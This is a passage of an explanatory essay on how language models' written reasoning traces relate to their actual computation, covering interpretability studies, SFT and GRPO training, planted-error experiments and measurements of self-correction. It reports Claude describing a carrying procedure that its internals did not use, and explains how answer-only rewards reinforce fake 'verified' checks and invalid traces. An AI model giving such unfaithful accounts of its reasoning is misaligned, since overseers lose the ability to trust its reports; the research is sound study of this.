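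Reasoning models write down a good deal of planning, so they may divide it between written and unwritten steps quite differently. The experiments used small models trained on only one kind of problem and one solution format. But they show that a trace can contain every value needed for the answer without containing the decision about which values to include. In the ticket problem, a reader can recompute 405 − 280 from the trace. But if the model overlooked the booking fee, the trace doesn't include a statement such as "ignore the fee" for the reader to object to.

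### Adding without written steps

Even when a model writes out detailed steps, it gets from one written value to the next by internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing out any steps. The researchers traced which features, or patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, contributed to the answer.

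The researchers found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the tracing showed no such procedure.

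Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers an explanation for the mismatch. The model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

An intervention supports the last-digit path. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36 in a citation of a journal founded in 1960. The model answered 1995, which is 36 plus 1959 (the year before the journal's founding). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

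Later studies of open-weight models also found parallel paths, but they differ on what each path computes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Separate groups of these neurons track the sum's position in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. A number's position in a cycle of 10 is its last digit, so the group that tracks it closely resembles the exact path in Claude.

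When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14 and converts it to February, without writing the 14. Some of its wrong answers came from converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, and transferred its internal state into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then output the correct sum (30 in this example).

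Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several open-weight models. While a model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the model's answer changed, giving 573. Swapping the units activity this way produced the intended answer in 51% of cases in Llama 3 8B, but in only 24% in the much larger Llama 3 70B. The main experiments used sums without carries, so they show little about how a carry gets from one column to the next.

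*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies carries in three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Probes could read carries from the hidden states of both the first and the last version. But attempts to change a carry inside the model rarely produced the answer that the new carry requires. One method succeeded in one of 64 cases for the first version and eight of 64 for the last, and another method never succeeded. Either the model stores carries in a more complicated way than these methods assume, or the methods changed the wrong places.

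Written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the model's attention to selected passages and let it continue from there. Blocking a sentence that applied a carry, such as one adding 2 + 4 + 1 for the hundreds, disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the preceding one, which worked out the carry, disrupted the last version significantly more than blocking a random pair. Apparently the model can recover the carry from either sentence, so a test that removes one sentence at a time may miss the importance of both. But blocking both also disrupted other digits, so the lost carry can't explain the whole effect.

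Dalton also gave each version the traces the others had written. Traces from the last version led to correct answers most often, whichever version was given them. This suggests that reinforcement learning improved what the model writes more than how well it uses a trace, although a version could have copied an answer it found in the trace.

Together with the Claude study, these results show why the timing of the text matters. Claude gave its answer before it described carrying a 1, so the description can't have contributed to that answer. If a model writes a carry, a check or any other line of arithmetic before its final answer, it can read the line back and use it, even if it computed each number in the line by a method that no textbook describes.

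### Setting up the equation and solving it

In the ticket problem, overlooking the fee and getting the subtraction wrong are mistakes at different stages. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the two stages separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on GSM8K problems, such as one about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The problems came in four forms, and the models answered them with and without written steps.

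| Task | Correct response | Average gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Evaluate 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Give an expression with the numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Give an expression with letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

Written steps helped greatly with calculation but much less with formulation. One reason is that the models were already better at formulating than at calculating when they answered directly. Their formulation was still far from perfect, with Llama 3 8B getting 45.7% of the expressions with letters right and Qwen2.5-32B getting 76.8%.

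An older result appears to conflict with this. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that asking a model to write only an equation before its answer helped little on GSM8K. The paper infers that the questions were too hard to translate into an equation without first reasoning in words. That may well have been true of 2022 models, but a model that writes only an equation must also evaluate the whole expression at once, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this could have been a large part of the difficulty.

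Cheng and colleagues also found the two stages inside Llama 3 8B when it answered simple problems without written steps. The choice of operation, such as addition for "buys", emerged around layers 13 and 14. The numbers reached the final position in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. When the researchers inserted the internal state for "x − y" from one problem into another that required 5 + 3, the answer changed from 8 to 2. So a model can form something like an equation without writing it, and when it does write one, the equation may record a choice it has already made.

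More recently, Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained models to write the stages of a physics solution separately (*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, August 2026). The models, which process images as well as text, first describe the physical system, including the relevant objects, principles and constraints, and only then turn the description into equations and calculate. The researchers argue that ordinary step-by-step feedback can miss errors in the description, because later steps may be reasonable even when the description they rest on is wrong.

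The models first learned from example solutions in the two-stage format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, correct format and the quality of the description, which another model graded against 8 to 12 criteria written for each problem. This training raised accuracy by an average of about 3 points across three physics benchmarks, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the PhysReason benchmark, however, the strongest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 54.0% to 53.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 28.7% to 32.1%.

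It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from separating the stages, because the example descriptions came from a newer model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and the student models may have picked up some of its knowledge of physics. The examples were essential to the gain. When Zhang and colleagues left them out but kept the graded descriptions, the 7B model did slightly worse on all five benchmarks than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

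Training on the two-stage examples also made the models appear to check their work less. Before this training, 61.8% of 500 responses from Qwen3-VL-8B contained expressions such as "wait", "rethink" or "verify". Afterwards, only 1.0% did. Its accuracy on the three main benchmarks changed by between −1.7 and +2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model now tends to set up the problem correctly before it calculates, so it has less to correct. This is plausible but unproven, because counting expressions can't show whether the earlier checks had corrected anything or whether the model still checks in other words.

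For the ticket problem, a separate first stage would contain a statement such as "ticket revenue is the takings minus the booking fee". The correct equation, 12a + 7c = 390, follows from that statement. A grader can also compare the statement with the question before any arithmetic begins. But a model that leaves the fee out of its equation can leave it out of the statement too, and substituting the answers into the equation will then not reveal the mistake.

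## How do models learn the routine?

### Copying the next word of an example

Supervised fine-tuning and distillation make each token of an example trace more probable. For a problem x and an example with tokens t₁ to tₙ, training lowers this loss:

L = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Suppose an example solution to the ticket problem ends with "12 × 25 + 7 × 15 = 405, which matches the takings." The model can learn to predict 405 by doing the sum or by copying the number from the question. Both ways reduce the loss equally, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the model carried out the check.

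The model can learn more from a check that fails than from one that passes. If the example substitutes 23 and 17, the total is 395, which isn't in the question, so the model can't copy it from there. But developers often keep only traces that end in the right answer, and the last check in such a trace usually passes.

### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the model's own attempts instead of examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used a typical reward: R is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i an "advantage":

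Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R)

Every token in the attempt receives this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The table shows four imagined attempts at the ticket problem. Their rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Check in the attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
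|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sum and gets 405 | 25 and 15 | 1 | +1 |
| Writes "= 405, correct" without doing the sum | 25 and 15 | 1 | +1 |
| Does the sum, gets 395 and ignores the mismatch | 23 and 17 | 0 | −1 |
| No check | 23 and 17 | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the empty check as strongly as the real one, and it discourages the correct sum that gave 395. Over many problems, it still favours useful checks, because an attempt that notices the 395 and corrects the subtraction earns 1 instead of 0. The standard reward depends only on the final answer, whereas some newer methods reward accurate checking itself.

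GRPO can also encourage long traces whether or not they improve the reasoning, because it divides each attempt's contribution to the training update by the attempt's length. A wrong attempt of 8,000 tokens receives an eighth of the penalty per token that a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens receives, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Liu and colleagues compared responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base with those from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that model by reinforcement learning alone. Wrong answers averaged about 1,040 characters in the base model and 8,210 in R1-Zero, while right answers averaged about 620 and 4,970.

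Liu and colleagues point out that harder questions probably explain part of the difference in length between right and wrong answers. To test the formula's effect, they trained a small Qwen model twice, once with the original formula and once without its divisions by length and standard deviation. The corrected version reached similar accuracy, but its responses stopped growing out of proportion to its reward, and its wrong answers were much shorter. This bias may account for at least some of the steady growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many researchers had interpreted as a sign of developing self-reflection.

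### Which parts of an example matter?

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley tested what a student model needs from the traces it copies. (This is not the group that labelled traces with Schoenfeld's episodes.) The Berkeley researchers took 4,618 traces with correct answers from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in different ways. They then trained a fresh copy of the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each damaged set and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

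| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before this training) | 54.2% (printed as 56.7%) |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
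| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

The paper's table gives the untrained student's average score as 56.7%, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%, the figure the paper gives elsewhere. Measured against the corrected figure, the student did slightly better after training on the shuffled traces rather than slightly worse.

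Training on wrong answers or removing keywords lowered the student's average score by about 3 points, and the true effect may be smaller. Just three problems on AIME 2024, a 30-problem benchmark, account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost with wrong answers. The keyword results also seem noisy, since removing 20% of the keyword sentences gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing all of them.

The result for 70% of digits is more surprising. At that rate, the ticket check "12 × 25 + 7 × 15 = 405" might become "82 × 60 + 3 × 19 = 725", still followed by "which matches". The student trained on thousands of traces with such false checks but lost only about 4 points. Training on false arithmetic doesn't necessarily teach a student to write it, because the correct digit can remain the best prediction. If the random digits are spread evenly over 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time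 at each position (30% unchanged, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. When the researchers replaced all digits, every digit became equally likely, which probably explains the drop to 2.7%. The student could also do arithmetic before the experiment, so it didn't have to learn it from these traces.

Disrupting the order of steps did much more harm. Another model divided each trace into steps at the points where the teacher backtracked, checked or changed direction. The researchers left the written solution after the trace unchanged. Training on shuffled steps gave the student lower scores on all four benchmarks than training on correct traces. Using steps from other problems did the most harm, even though each step came from a trace with a correct answer. The student trained on those steps produced text that included a "Case 2" without a "Case 1" and referred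 to earlier steps that did not exist.

The student trained with 67% of the steps deleted learned to use the vocabulary of reflection. It used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as the untrained student and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its accuracy was about the same, at 53.5%. The 45-fold increase may not amount to many keywords, because the untrained student used almost none (at most 0.01 per response in a separate count, against 39 to 261 after training on intact traces). Li and colleagues note that responses became shorter as they deleted more steps, which could have lowered accuracy by itself.

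The shuffled traces avoid both problems. Students trained on them wrote longer responses with more keywords than the student trained on intact traces, but did worse. They had learned to write phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" but not when to use them. More than 92% of the responses began with such a phrase, when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

Correct worked solutions could not replace long traces. When the researchers trained the student on short solutions from a public dataset, its accuracy fell on every benchmark, for example from 67.5% to 55.0% on AMC 2023. They conclude that the student needs examples that show how to handle errors and dead ends in a logical order.

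### Why reinforcement learning helped Qwen more than Llama

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

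Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished with a score of about 60%, and Llama with about 30%.

To explain the gap, the researchers looked for four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before the training. This is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways. So the researchers "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown traces with chosen behaviours before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had.

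Two controls tested whether longer responses alone could explain the improvement. One set of priming traces had an empty chain of thought, and the other had a chain of placeholder tokens as long as the real traces. Llama's final score was about 30 to 35% with either set, roughly the same as without priming. Priming Qwen with empty chains lowered its performance, as it stopped using the behaviours.

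Llama also did as well when primed with traces that all ended in wrong solutions as when primed with the ordinary traces. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct answers. However, a trace that ends in a wrong solution can still contain many sound checks, such as correctly noting that an attempt gives 280 and misses the target, so the experiment doesn't show that false checks prime a model as well as true ones.

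When the priming traces contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced the use of subgoals and working backwards. This makes sense in Countdown, where a player can try many combinations and immediately compare each result with the target. Few problems have such an easy and decisive check, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to vary from task to task.

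At first, Qwen commented on its attempts with remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it listed one attempt after another, without comment, until it reached the target. A count of verification phrases would have shown a decline, although the model must still have distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones to stop at the right point. The reward never depended on the remarks, so dropping them did not reduce it.

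Models may learn these behaviours partly from the text they are first trained on. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found few examples of verification or backtracking. They then built one training set from documents rich in the four behaviours and another from documents with almost none, and had a Qwen model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. After further training on the rich set, Llama improved through reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen, but it improved little after training on the other set.

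Liu and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-3B needed preparation to gain much from reinforcement learning, which on its own raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. When they first trained the model on more mathematical text, it reached 14.8% or 20.7%, depending on the text. But this text could have taught it mathematics as well as habits of checking, so the comparison is weaker evidence about checking than Gandhi and colleagues' matched sets.

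### Where "wait" and "aha" come from

DeepSeek described an "aha moment" during the training of R1-Zero, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark this behaviour. DeepSeek had given R1-Zero no example traces to imitate, so the ability seemed to be new and to have emerged from reinforcement learning.

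Liu and colleagues checked whether the behaviour was new by giving 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before reinforcement learning. They used R1-Zero's prompt format, which describes an assistant that thinks before it answers. The base model already wrote "Aha!", "wait" and "We should verify the problem conditions again". In one response about Pascal's triangle it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking."

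Counting reflections by phrase alone would have been unreliable. One response, for instance, contained "check again" only as part of a plan to try successive values of k. The researchers therefore counted a reflection only when both a keyword search and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified one. They also found that Qwen models often write "double-check" and "check again", while Llama models often write "think again". They suspect that this difference comes from the models' original training text.

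Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent, but more reflection didn't reliably come with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. They add that reflection might still have helped during training by making the model explore more.

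A model can also learn to correct itself without such phrases. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-style training in which the model developed complex self-correction but never wrote anything like "Wait, wait. That's an aha moment". Qwen's silent search in Countdown is similar.

A base model may use the phrases without being able to reason in the same way. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether it can by trying to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining them. They grouped sentences from a reasoning model's traces by the hidden states behind them, which gave 5 to 15 categories per model. For each category, they then found a vector (a list of numbers) that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its hidden state.

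In the combined system, the base model generates the text. The reasoning model processes the same text, and wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determines which vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed.

The result depended on how developers had trained the reasoning model. The combined system closed about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For example, pairing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement-trained model that scored 97.2% on grade-school problems raised accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%. Pairing it with a distilled model that scored 97.6% raised accuracy only from 69.4% to 78.4%.

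Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation also teaches new operations. Several controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. In the models trained this way, the vectors acted on only about 5 to 12% of tokens, and replacing them with random vectors lowered accuracy below the unaided base model's. Steering towards randomly chosen categories closed only 20 to 28% of the gap.

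The second half is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, the small gain for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors. Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when they gave it only the question, but 0.0% when they used R1-Zero's prompt format. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains partly by adapting a model to a format.

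### Teaching correction with planted errors

If models can learn new operations by copying, developers might teach them to correct errors directly, using examples that contain an error followed by its correction. Two studies tried this and got different results.

Ye and colleagues returned to their iGSM problems in *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems* (2024). The most common mistake models make on these problems is to start computing a quantity before they have computed the values it depends on. In the backpack example, a model might start on the number of film studios at Central High before it has worked out the two numbers that add up to it. The researchers inserted such mistakes into correct solutions, followed each one immediately with the correct step, and trained models from scratch on the edited solutions.

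These models solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. They rarely imitated the inserted errors, even when about half of the steps in their training solutions had an error inserted before them. Within a reasonable range, more errors in the training text led to higher accuracy. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from fake errors, which they made by taking a random later step of the solution, placing it too early and then "correcting" it to the proper step.

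The same data helped much less when it was introduced later. When the researchers took a model that had seen only error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small set of additional weights on the error data, its accuracy barely changed. Adjusting all the weights worked but required a lot of data. Error detection was far easier to add. Light fine-tuning was enough for a model to recognise faulty steps with more than 99% accuracy, so a model can learn to detect errors without learning to correct them.

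In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudokus. A fifth of the training traces contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" and the correct step. The training taught the models to predict the announcement and the correction, but not the errors.

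Compared with training on clean traces, this raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, the researchers cut traces off right after an error and let the models continue. Some errors were planted, and the rest were natural ones made by versions of the same models trained only on clean traces.

| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
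|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time, sometimes right after writing that there was a mistake.

The planted errors were fairly realistic. For multiplication, the researchers modelled them on observed errors, and their generator could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. A planted error can appear anywhere, whereas a model tends to make its natural errors in the particular places where its own computation goes wrong.

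As with the ticket problem, a model can't catch an error by recomputing a step if it makes the same error again. It can notice a planted 106,252 if it would calculate 96,252 itself, but not if it tends to get 106,252 at that point. The repeated steps fit this explanation, but the Sudoku results fit it less well. A model could check a Sudoku move against the rules without working it out again, yet Qwen still missed nearly all natural errors.

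The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Ye and colleagues' models saw corrections throughout their training, while Wu and colleagues added them to models that had already learned to solve problems without them, which Ye and colleagues had also found harder. The models also made different types of error. In iGSM, the model chooses a quantity from many candidates and can then concentrate on that one. Ye and colleagues suggest that this helps it notice that the quantity isn't ready, so the second look uses information that the first did not. After a slip in a multiplication, the model has no such new information to use.

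Wu and colleagues think their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been so effective at teaching models to correct themselves, since the models practise on their own errors. This is plausible, but they did not train any models with reinforcement learning for comparison.

### Traces from the wrong maze

A trace may even help without meaning anything, as the students that learned from corrupted digits suggest. A group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati has argued for this view. Because it is hard to tell whether a long trace in natural language is valid, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and A*, a standard search algorithm.

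A* keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it estimates the total path length by adding the distance travelled so far to the estimated distance to the goal. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. Each line of the trace records one of these operations, so a program can replay the trace and detect any illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

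The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct A* trace and path for each maze. Others learned from the correct path and a trace from a different maze. The researchers later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes with traces in English. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

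| Traces used for training | From scratch, branching mazes | From scratch, random-wall mazes | Qwen3-8B, branching mazes | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only paths | 10.0% | Not reported | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as models trained from scratch on correct traces. On branching mazes, even irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, so the gain can't have come from following the search.

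Reinforcement learning on the final path did not make valid traces more common either. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On branching mazes, that share stayed at about 98%. The test is strict, since one faulty operation makes a trace invalid, but the result is consistent with the reward formula, which gives no credit for a valid trace. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, makes this point about reinforcement learning in general.

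Differences in consistency may explain why these results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that foreign or shuffled steps do serious damage. A swapped trace is still a complete A* search in the right order, and every training example has one, so a model can learn to write such a trace and ignore its information about the maze. Shuffled mathematics traces have no stable order to learn. In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces increased, which supports this explanation. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

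The models also differed in what they had learned beforehand. A model trained from scratch on mazes learns to use a trace as information only if its training data makes that useful. Li and colleagues' student model had already learned from ordinary text that later sentences depend on earlier ones, so irrelevant steps could mislead it.

The Qwen3-8B results fit this second explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with their other results, because training with swapped traces greatly improved on the original model's 1.3% accuracy. But training on paths alone raised accuracy just as much, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces raised accuracy on the unfamiliar corridor mazes by 21 points. On cave-like mazes, however, the model did better with no traces (61.5%) than with correct ones (53.4%), and did worst with swapped ones (38.1%).

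## How often does a check change the answer?

The most direct way to measure what checks achieve is to compare a model's answers before and after a check. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion weights, on five mathematics benchmarks. These ranged from Math500, where the best models score above 95%, to the much harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote 3,427 traces, with 32 for each of the 60 AIME problems and one to four for each of the other problems.

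### Comparing successive answers

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read every trace line by line and listed each line that gave a candidate answer. It also listed lines that were one trivial step away from an answer, such as a line giving a number when the problem asked for its last three digits. It was instructed not to judge whether an answer was right, and a rule-based program did that afterwards.

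Four people reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%. They saw only what the extractor had found, so they couldn't tell how many candidates it missed. However, versions of the extractor with a different model or prompt found the first candidate at similar points in the traces.

Kang and colleagues then sorted each pair of successive answers into one of five types, which the ticket problem can illustrate:

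| Change between two answers | Example (number of adults) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 25, then 25 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | 23, then 23 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong, then right | 23, then 25 | Corrective |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 23, then 24 | Neither |
| Right, then wrong | 25, then 23 | Neither |

Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of later candidate answers repeated the previous one, while the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. They report that the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, although the averages in their table give about 15% to 41%. This text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

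Six of the eight models also gave more candidate answers per trace on Math500 than on AIME 2024. The researchers conclude that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. That conclusion fits the number of answers but not the amount of text. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 candidates on Math500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, but wrote about 2,300 tokens after the first candidate on Math500 and about 3,700 on AIME 2024.

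### How many wrong answers do models fix?

The corrective share can be low even when the checks are good, because most candidate answers are right and a good check of a right answer confirms it. On Math500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong in 7.8% of traces, and traces averaged 5.9 changes from one candidate to the next. If the model had checked perfectly, correcting every wrong first answer at the next attempt and then keeping the right one, the corrective share would still have been only 0.078 / 5.9, or about 1.3%.

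The share of wrong first answers that a model goes on to fix is more informative. The accuracies in the paper's tables give a net version of it:

net share fixed = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100 − first-answer accuracy)

This is a net figure because models also change some right answers to wrong ones, so the true share of fixed answers is at least as high. The table shows the formula's results for two of the models.

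| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: first → final | Net share fixed | DeepSeek-R1-0528: first → final | Net share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 2% | 89.6 → 90.0 | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 9% | 85.8 → 86.2 | 3% |
| AMC | 91.6 → 92.8 | 14% | 96.4 → 95.8 | Net loss |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 → 80.3 | 28% | 78.4 → 82.6 | 19% |
| Math500 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67% | 95.2 → 98.4 | 67% |
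| Average accuracy | 81.2 → 84.7 | 19% | 89.1 → 90.6 | 14% |

On average, reflection after the first answer removed less than a fifth of either model's errors. Both models fixed about two thirds of their wrong first answers on Math500, but almost none on AIME 2024.

The Math500 figure is probably too high, and it is based on only about 39 wrong first answers for Qwen3-8B and 24 for DeepSeek-R1. If the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer, the model's real answer later in the trace would look like a correction. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, which is not much less than the 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers that counted as wrong. In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first detected answer, and it scored 94.4% on Math500 instead of 92.2%. Starting from 94.4%, the net share of wrong first answers fixed is 54%.

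That still leaves a wide gap between easy and hard problems. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a possible explanation, called the error depth hypothesis. It holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them are in the setup or the logic, where a second look helps less. In that study, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of a DeepSeek model's, and GPT-3.5 corrected a much larger share of its errors. The same could apply to easy and hard problems. An error on an easy problem may be a slip like 405 − 280 = 115, while an error on a hard one may be more like overlooking the booking fee. Kang and colleagues did not classify the errors, so their data can't confirm this.

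Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly compared the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones in *FoE* (short for "forest of errors", their term for the way one error leads to others). They report how often later solutions fixed, spoiled or failed to fix the first one, leaving out cases where both were right. Based on these figures, the five models fixed about 5 to 8% of their wrong first solutions on AIME 2025, and 1 to 4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

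Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, later solutions introduced an error in 15.5% of the cases they counted and corrected one in 5.4%. If the later solutions had always determined the final answer, leaving them out should have raised the model's accuracy by about 4 points. When the researchers left them out, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, from 61.1% to 61.3%. Perhaps the model often returns to its first answer after a bad later attempt, so many of the wrong later solutions don't change the final answer.

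### Checks before the first answer

None of these figures includes checks that a model makes before its first candidate answer. If a trace computes 405 − 280 = 115, recalculates it as 125 and only then gives 25 adults, Kang and colleagues record a right first answer and no correction. About 70% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's tokens come before its first candidate, so it could make many such checks there, and some first answers may be right because of them.

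Long and colleagues studied checks of intermediate results, wherever they occur in the trace. They split the traces into steps at line breaks and had GPT-5 label a step as reflective if it explicitly monitored or revised the model's reasoning. In many cases, a third or more of the steps were reflective. GPT-5 then used the surrounding text to classify each reflective step as a change of strategy or a recheck. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40 to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks.

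GPT-5 classed a recheck as corrective only if it revealed an error in the earlier result and the model replaced that result with a correct one. It classed all other rechecks as confirmatory. The 85 to 95% of rechecks that Long and colleagues describe as confirmatory therefore include some that missed a real error, as well as those that approved a correct result. A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found 54 corrective and 428 confirmatory rechecks, so 11% of the rechecks were corrective. GPT-5 agreed with the expert on 88.7% of all the steps.

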